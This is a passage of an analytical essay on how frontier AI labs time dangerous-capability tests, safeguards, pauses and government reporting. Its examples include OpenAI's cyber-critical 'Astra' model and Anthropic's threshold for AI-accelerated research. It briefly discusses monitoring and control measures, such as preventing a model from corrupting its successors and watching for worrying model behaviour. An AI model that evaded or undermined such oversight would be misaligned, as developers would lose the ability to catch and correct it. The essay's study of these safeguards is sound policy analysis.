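OpenAI faced a situation like this with Astra in August 2026. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of tests led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day. The critical level is the highest in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools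 and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The tests worked, but not all the safeguards were ready. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, had pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a model at that level, and that the framework said little about the tests themselves.

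OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It attributed the slowdown partly to an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so the Astra result wasn't the only cause.

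OpenAI had some general warning from Claude Mythos Preview and its own GPT-5.5. Anyone who heeded it had from April to August to prepare. But the model already existed when a test result triggered OpenAI's strictest rules, so the company had to slow down to gain time.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing release gives a company time to respond even after a capability has arrived. It offers less protection against theft or misuse inside the company, because the model still exists, and it doesn't stop other developers from building a similar one.

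### Improvements after a model passes

A model can become more capable after it passes its tests, without any retraining, as the earlier figures for tools and harnesses show. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its testers to leave some room for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make within months, but said their effect was very hard to estimate.

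Anthropic had no measure of how much fine-tuning, better prompting and better harnesses added up to, so it tested again after six months' worth of them. Six months can contain many small improvements or one very large one, and the next test would be due on the same date either way. If the large one came in the first week, the model could have a dangerous ability for more than five months before the next test was due.

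Even techniques that already exist can be missing from a test. Anthropic's 2024 review found that it had run some evaluations without step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. The estimates from Davidson and colleagues given earlier suggest that leaving out either technique could, on some tasks, hide more progress than a sixfold buffer allows for. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and said it had begun to track these gaps.

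More frequent tests with the best available tools would shorten the delay, but they wouldn't reveal an improvement nobody had thought of. The problem is worse for models anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them after a bad result.

### Use inside the company

A company can use a model for months before releasing it. During that time, a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could speed up work on its successor. A test just before release comes too late for all of these.

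OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic's current policy covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models from misbehaviour or automated research. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research with no human involvement.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of deciding that the model meets the description. If that decision takes two months, outsiders may wait three months for the analysis. The decision can also be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its thresholds for AI research with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR later questioned the company's judgement about its July models, as described earlier.

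Regular risk reports also go out of date quickly. Each one describes Anthropic's models on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises almost fourfold in six months. At double that pace, it rises fifteenfold in that time, so a reader could be relying on a report about models with a fifteenth of the newest models' effective compute.

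Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Quarterly reporting can't give outsiders much warning of a change like that. They would need to hear about an internal model when its developer first sees the change, which may be before anyone has finished a formal assessment.

### The effective compute of an unfamiliar method

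A developer can follow a rule that requires a test after a fourfold rise in effective compute only if it can tell when the rise has happened. It can tell when the rise comes from ordinary scaling, because it knows how much compute it used, but when the rise comes from a new method, it first has to run experiments with both the old method and the new one.

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, using data on subjects such as coding and science. In its 2025 policy, the company called this an open research question and warned that it might replace the measure. Measurements taken only during pretraining would have missed almost all of o1's improvement, which came from reasoning training afterward. The same policy also included automated tests in dangerous subjects, which could have detected the improvement in the finished model.

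Developers may be unable to convert test scores into effective compute. If every older model scores close to zero on a task, they have no curve for estimating how much larger the old kind of model would have to be to match the new model's score. And if the new method is scale-dependent, an estimate from small models can be far too low for the full-size one.

Once a developer understands a method, it can compensate for the gain. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to limit further training to less than a fourfold rise if a model was just below a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. A developer that knew a method gave a tenfold gain could train the next model with a tenth of the compute and, in principle, stay at the same level. If it guessed that the gain was twofold and only halved the compute, it would end up with a fivefold rise, more than a fourfold buffer allows.

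A cautious developer could therefore start with a much smaller run whenever it tries an unfamiliar method, test the result, and increase the scale in steps. This is slower, but the smaller runs would provide some of the data needed to measure effective compute and give the safety team models to test before the largest one exists.

### What the law requires on timing

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed legal guidance on timing. Companies must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, either by signing the code or in another way. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at suitable points throughout its life. They can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. They must update the full assessment if they have reason to think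 their case for the model's safety no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

A new method could trigger an update before the six months are over, but only once the company realises that the method has undermined its earlier assessment. The Code allows but doesn't require companies to choose trigger points that suit new ideas, such as the first successful use of an unfamiliar training method.

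California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state can therefore learn about an unreleased model, though perhaps three months after the company does. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it nearly doubles in that time.

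New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Faster reports could help other companies and governments prepare for a danger that one developer has just discovered. But because the reports come after an incident, they give no warning of the first one.

Neither state law sets a fixed interval for dangerous-capability tests, so how often companies must test depends largely on what they promise in their own frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it can't easily penalise a company for testing late if the framework sets no deadline.

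*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how specific those promises were. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored 100% on testing frequency because its framework set both a time interval and an amount of compute between tests. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

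The scores are based on how clear companies' commitments are, and don't measure how well the tests work or whether companies keep their word. Naver's high score doesn't mean it would detect a dangerous jump sooner than OpenAI would. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because two months after the study the company replaced the policy that was scored, which had the fourfold and six-month rules.

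Two other results matter more when progress comes from new ideas. No company scored above 50% on accounting for improvements made after training, and seven of the 12 scored 10% or less. All 12 scored 10% or less on looking for unidentified kinds of danger. More frequent testing does little to catch a new kind of dangerous ability, because the scheduled tests may not cover it.

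## What short notice means for if-then commitments

Companies' own frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) details the weapons example mentioned earlier. The tripwire, the ability that triggers the commitment, might be that a model can give a malicious person with a college education, six months and $50,000 a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If tests show that a model is close to the tripwire, the developer must have its safeguards ready or hold the model back. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

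An if-then commitment assumes that safeguards can be ready when a model reaches the tripwire. A company can try to ensure this by forecasting when that will happen and hiring accordingly. If the forecast is wrong, the company has to delay the model until the safeguards are ready. Forecasts have missed some capabilities by years, so the commitment depends heavily on the company's willingness to wait. The wait could be long, because in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any particular date.

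A jump also makes the tests less useful. The most convincing test would have novices attempt the laboratory work with a model's help, but Active Site's trial of this kind took eight weeks. Developers mostly use quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes could be just short of it or well beyond it. If scores rise gradually, a developer can schedule the slow test in advance. After a jump, a model may pass all the quick tests at once, and the developer then needs a two-month trial to find out whether its rule applies.

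### Repairs and their costs

Developers and governments could make up for lost notice in several ways, which have different drawbacks and address different kinds of loss.

| Repair | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the alarm further below the tripwire | Single steps of moderate size | More false alarms |
| Build safeguards before any alarm | Steps, faster progress and abilities nobody tracks | Money and staff spent on dangers that may not arrive |
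| Sound the alarm when progress speeds up | Faster progress | Months of measurement, and disputes about the cause |
| Sound the alarm when a new method tests well | Single steps caused by ideas | Extra experiments and delayed training runs |
| Pause when safeguards are late | Every kind of loss, but only for the developer's own models | Lost income, lost benefits and a smaller lead |
| Report to government before release | Secrecy | Possible leaks, and officials need the skill to use the reports |

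Setting the alarm to go off earlier is the simplest repair, although developers don't know how to build in a margin wide enough to cover a tenfold gain from a new idea. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the developer has to do in response. If only one alarm in four is correct, a response is worthwhile when its expense and disruption amount to less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent. Hiring more security staff easily passes that test where weapons are concerned, but withdrawing a model that scientists use for drug research may not. It makes sense to respond to weak signs with light measures and reserve disruptive ones for strong signs.

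Building safeguards early helps against any kind of surprise because it shortens response time. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has already done six of its nine months of work. If a new method then adds seven months' worth of progress, the developer finishes two months early instead of four months late. If the pace of progress doubles, the developer finishes three months early instead of three months late. If a dangerous ability appears with no warning, the developer finishes three months late instead of nine.

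Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how long one safeguard took. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding the holes in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its internal method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for such holes in return for rewards. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet its deadline of 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. If it had waited for an alarm before starting, and the pace of progress had then doubled, models would have improved during the work by as much as they used to in 15 months.

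Karnofsky points out that many different dangers call for the same protections, such as strong security for the model itself, so choosing what to build first is less risky. Some work still has to wait until the model exists, such as testing how well it refuses dangerous requests.

A rule could also apply when a new method does well in small tests. Suppose the tests suggest a fivefold compute-equivalent gain, or about seven months of progress, and the tripwire is 12 months away. If the developer uses the method at full scale immediately, it has five months to do nine months of work. Delaying the method by four months would not help, because ordinary progress would continue and the model would still reach the tripwire in month five. The developer has to either keep the method out of its largest runs until month nine, or use it now and pause for four months just short of the tripwire.

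OpenAI had conclusive results from reasoning training ten or eleven months before it released o1-preview, so a rule like this could have given its safety staff enough time. But small tests exaggerate some gains and understate others, so a developer would sometimes delay a harmless model or fail to delay a dangerous one.

A pause can make up for any shortfall in the developer's preparations, but the delay harms other people as well as the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He still argues for slower progress, so that work on the risks has time to keep up.

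Reporting to government can give officials warning that secrecy would otherwise deny them, but it can't give them more warning than the company itself has. If OpenAI had reported its reasoning results in late 2023, officials would have had at least ten months more warning than the public. With Astra, they would have gained only about a day, because OpenAI announced its conclusion the day after reaching it.

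In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These could improve a company's own checks without giving officials timely warning. Evaluators with an employee's access inside a company could learn of a new capability almost as soon as its staff do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

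### Using the pace of research as an alarm

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets out a detailed plan for an alarm based on the pace of progress when AI speeds up AI research. It sets the danger level at AI that could triple a company's rate of algorithmic progress compared with 2020–23. If better methods used to halve the compute needed for a given result each year, they would now cut it to an eighth each year. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra compute, except that the starting model would already be extremely capable.

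The first alarm goes off when the company's rate of progress has doubled and AI is a plausible reason. Every two months, the company checks whether it has made three years' worth of progress in the past 18 months. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough to set off the alarm. Using 18 months otherwise reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky run for a lasting change.

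These periods are long compared with the warning a company might get. If algorithmic progress suddenly doubles in speed, from threefold a year to ninefold, while compute keeps growing fivefold, overall progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast. A capability that was 12 months away then arrives in eight and a half. The six-month test leaves two and a half months' notice, or as little as two weeks if the company's last check came slightly too early. The 18-month test comes more than nine months after the capability arrives.

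To allow for a sudden speed-up, Forethought added a second alarm that needs no historical data. The company might give a new model ten AI research tasks to do alone. The tasks have to be easy enough that a model able to triple the rate of progress would almost certainly pass. If the model passes, the company pauses and lets a few employees use it in a controlled experiment. If the company then decides to continue, it reviews the decision every month for six months. This alarm can go off before faster research has produced a stronger model, but each false alarm causes a delay.

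After either alarm, the company has to stop unless it has demanding safeguards ready. Its security has to withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and its monitoring has to prevent a model from corrupting its successors. A responsible outside organisation has to approve any decision to improve capabilities quickly. No company could build all of this during a short pause, so the plan still depends on early preparation. Forethought describes the plan as a rough note and leaves most details of the safeguards open.

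An earlier sign might come from how much AI speeds up researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speed-up for Anthropic's researchers if AI has doubled the company's overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and she uses a range of two to three times. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the labour speed-up higher, at perhaps ten times by now, with great uncertainty.

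In the same model, AI that doubles researchers' output makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A company that could measure how much AI helps its researchers would therefore have warning long before its overall pace of progress doubled.

Surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Forethought recommends randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the AI.

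### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's current policy includes an alarm based on the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of that pace, meaning as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

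This alarm goes off later than Forethought's because Anthropic also counts progress from compute. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally and compute doesn't speed up, overall progress doubles only when algorithmic progress triples. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's alarm is close to the level that Forethought already considers extremely dangerous.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August it reported that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. On 26 October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that it had been late to notice one before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks. On 9 November Anthropic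 wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Because the rule also counted expected progress, Anthropic could act before it had proof. If the rule had counted only observed progress, the company would have had to observe a full year at the doubled pace before acting, and its models would have improved as much in that year as in two ordinary years. It might then have spent more time arguing about whether the pace had fully doubled, since METR's main estimate was a factor of 1.9.

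Anthropic could have used this advantage sooner. METR calculated from the private version of the August report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. If Anthropic expected the trend to keep rising, it had a good case for declaring the threshold met in August. At nearly double the normal pace, the three-month wait allowed about six months of ordinary progress.

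Anthropic had reasons to hesitate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. Most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

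The cause of faster progress affects which safeguards a company needs much more than when it needs them. If the pace doubles, the next dangerous capability arrives in half the time, whether the speedup came from AI, hiring or a good idea. Once a company has observed the faster pace, Forethought recommends at least a temporary pause while the company investigates the cause.

A developer that relies on forecasts can also miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic had relied on forecasts like these, it would have seen no reason to declare the threshold met.

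### The evidence outsiders could not see

Anthropic prevented METR from publishing material that included forecasts of how future models would perform. Zinner notes that the company hasn't told investors which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has issued its warning but can't judge how much time they have.

The uncertainty is large enough to change a government's plans. Suppose a government needs nine months to prepare for a capability that is 12 months away at the old pace. It would have just over nine months at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times the old pace), but only four at the high end (3 times). Some of the evidence that might narrow this range exists, but only Anthropic and a few people at METR have seen it. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models.

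Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up rivals. That is a serious reason for secrecy, since faster rivals would leave everyone with less notice. But Anthropic could say roughly when it expects the acceleration and how large it will be, without explaining how it will achieve it. It could also publish the date each new model became available to most of its staff, which METR used to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and see the full report.

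Outside review also takes time. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports about three months after each report. If the pace of progress has doubled, the models covered in each review are behind the newest ones by what used to be six months of progress.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop work when it met the threshold. Its plans for that stage include recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. On 30 November the company added a 14-day wait, which it may later lengthen, before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic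 has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

METR needs about two weeks for one evaluation, so a two-week waiting period might let testers find a problem before the model starts helping to build its successor. But two weeks is far too short to build a missing safeguard, and even 90 days is only a third of the nine months in the earlier example. The waiting period mainly helps a company whose safeguards are already in place.

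Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per model generation almost absurdly small. If six more generations of Claude follow once rapid self-improvement begins, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits add up to 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. He had earlier compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver needs to stop.

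In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible. He and his colleagues think it will take many years to make the risk very small. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want to use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would want companies to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

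These critics think that waiting for a trigger wastes the warning we already have. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Karnofsky, who had defended if-then commitments as a compromise, admitted that they could probably never be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent.

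Whatever one thinks of an immediate pause, the critics are right that work on the safeguards should start early. Anthropic needed seven and a half months to build one of them, and a company that expects its pace to double has no good reason to wait for a trigger before starting the rest.

### When rivals don't wait

In 2024 Karnofsky could describe Anthropic's policy as a commitment to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready, though earlier versions had narrow exceptions for reckless behaviour by others. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it planned to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to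 do safety research on the most advanced models.

The change reduced what the research threshold requires. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have needed, at a minimum, security meant to stop states from stealing it. When the company met its new threshold in November, it told investors it was "evaluating the implications".

Short notice makes promises like the old one much harder to keep. With plenty of notice, a developer can finish its safeguards before the dangerous model is ready, so keeping the promise costs only money. In the earlier example, the developer would have had three months to spare, but the 7-month step forces it to pause for four months instead. Leading developers are six or seven months ahead of the best downloadable models in hacking. The pause would use up more than half of that lead, and a closer rival might overtake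 the developer.

Karnofsky foresaw this and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for when a developer without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. Forethought would also let a company exceed its speed limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Such clauses are weak because each company can cite the others' behavior to justify using them, and companies are most likely to do so when everyone is moving fast. Companies also keep most of the evidence about their research secret, which makes it hard to demonstrate that a rival is less cautious. Outside oversight that rivals could see and trust would make the exception harder to abuse.

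One argument for the weaker promise is that a company can more freely admit crossing a threshold if it doesn't then have to stop. If it does have to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model falls just short. Anthropic's record since February supports this argument only partly. In November it declared the threshold met even though METR's evidence was uncertain. But the new policy was already in force in August, when the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and the private one added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

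Companies don't always abandon their commitments. OpenAI paused some of its training over Astra, but it did so partly because of a security incident, so the pause is weak evidence of what a company would do if a rule alone required a long and expensive stop.

Karnofsky wanted companies to try out if-then commitments first so that governments could turn the workable ones into law, perhaps from about 2026, and he thought international agreements would probably have to follow. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies racing for large commercial opportunities. A national law would stop domestic companies from gaining by ignoring the rules, but it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Legislators who started writing one only after an alarm would take too long. They could instead pass the requirements in advance, to take effect when a developer observes or expects a specified change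 in the pace of progress, provided that someone outside the company can check the evidence.
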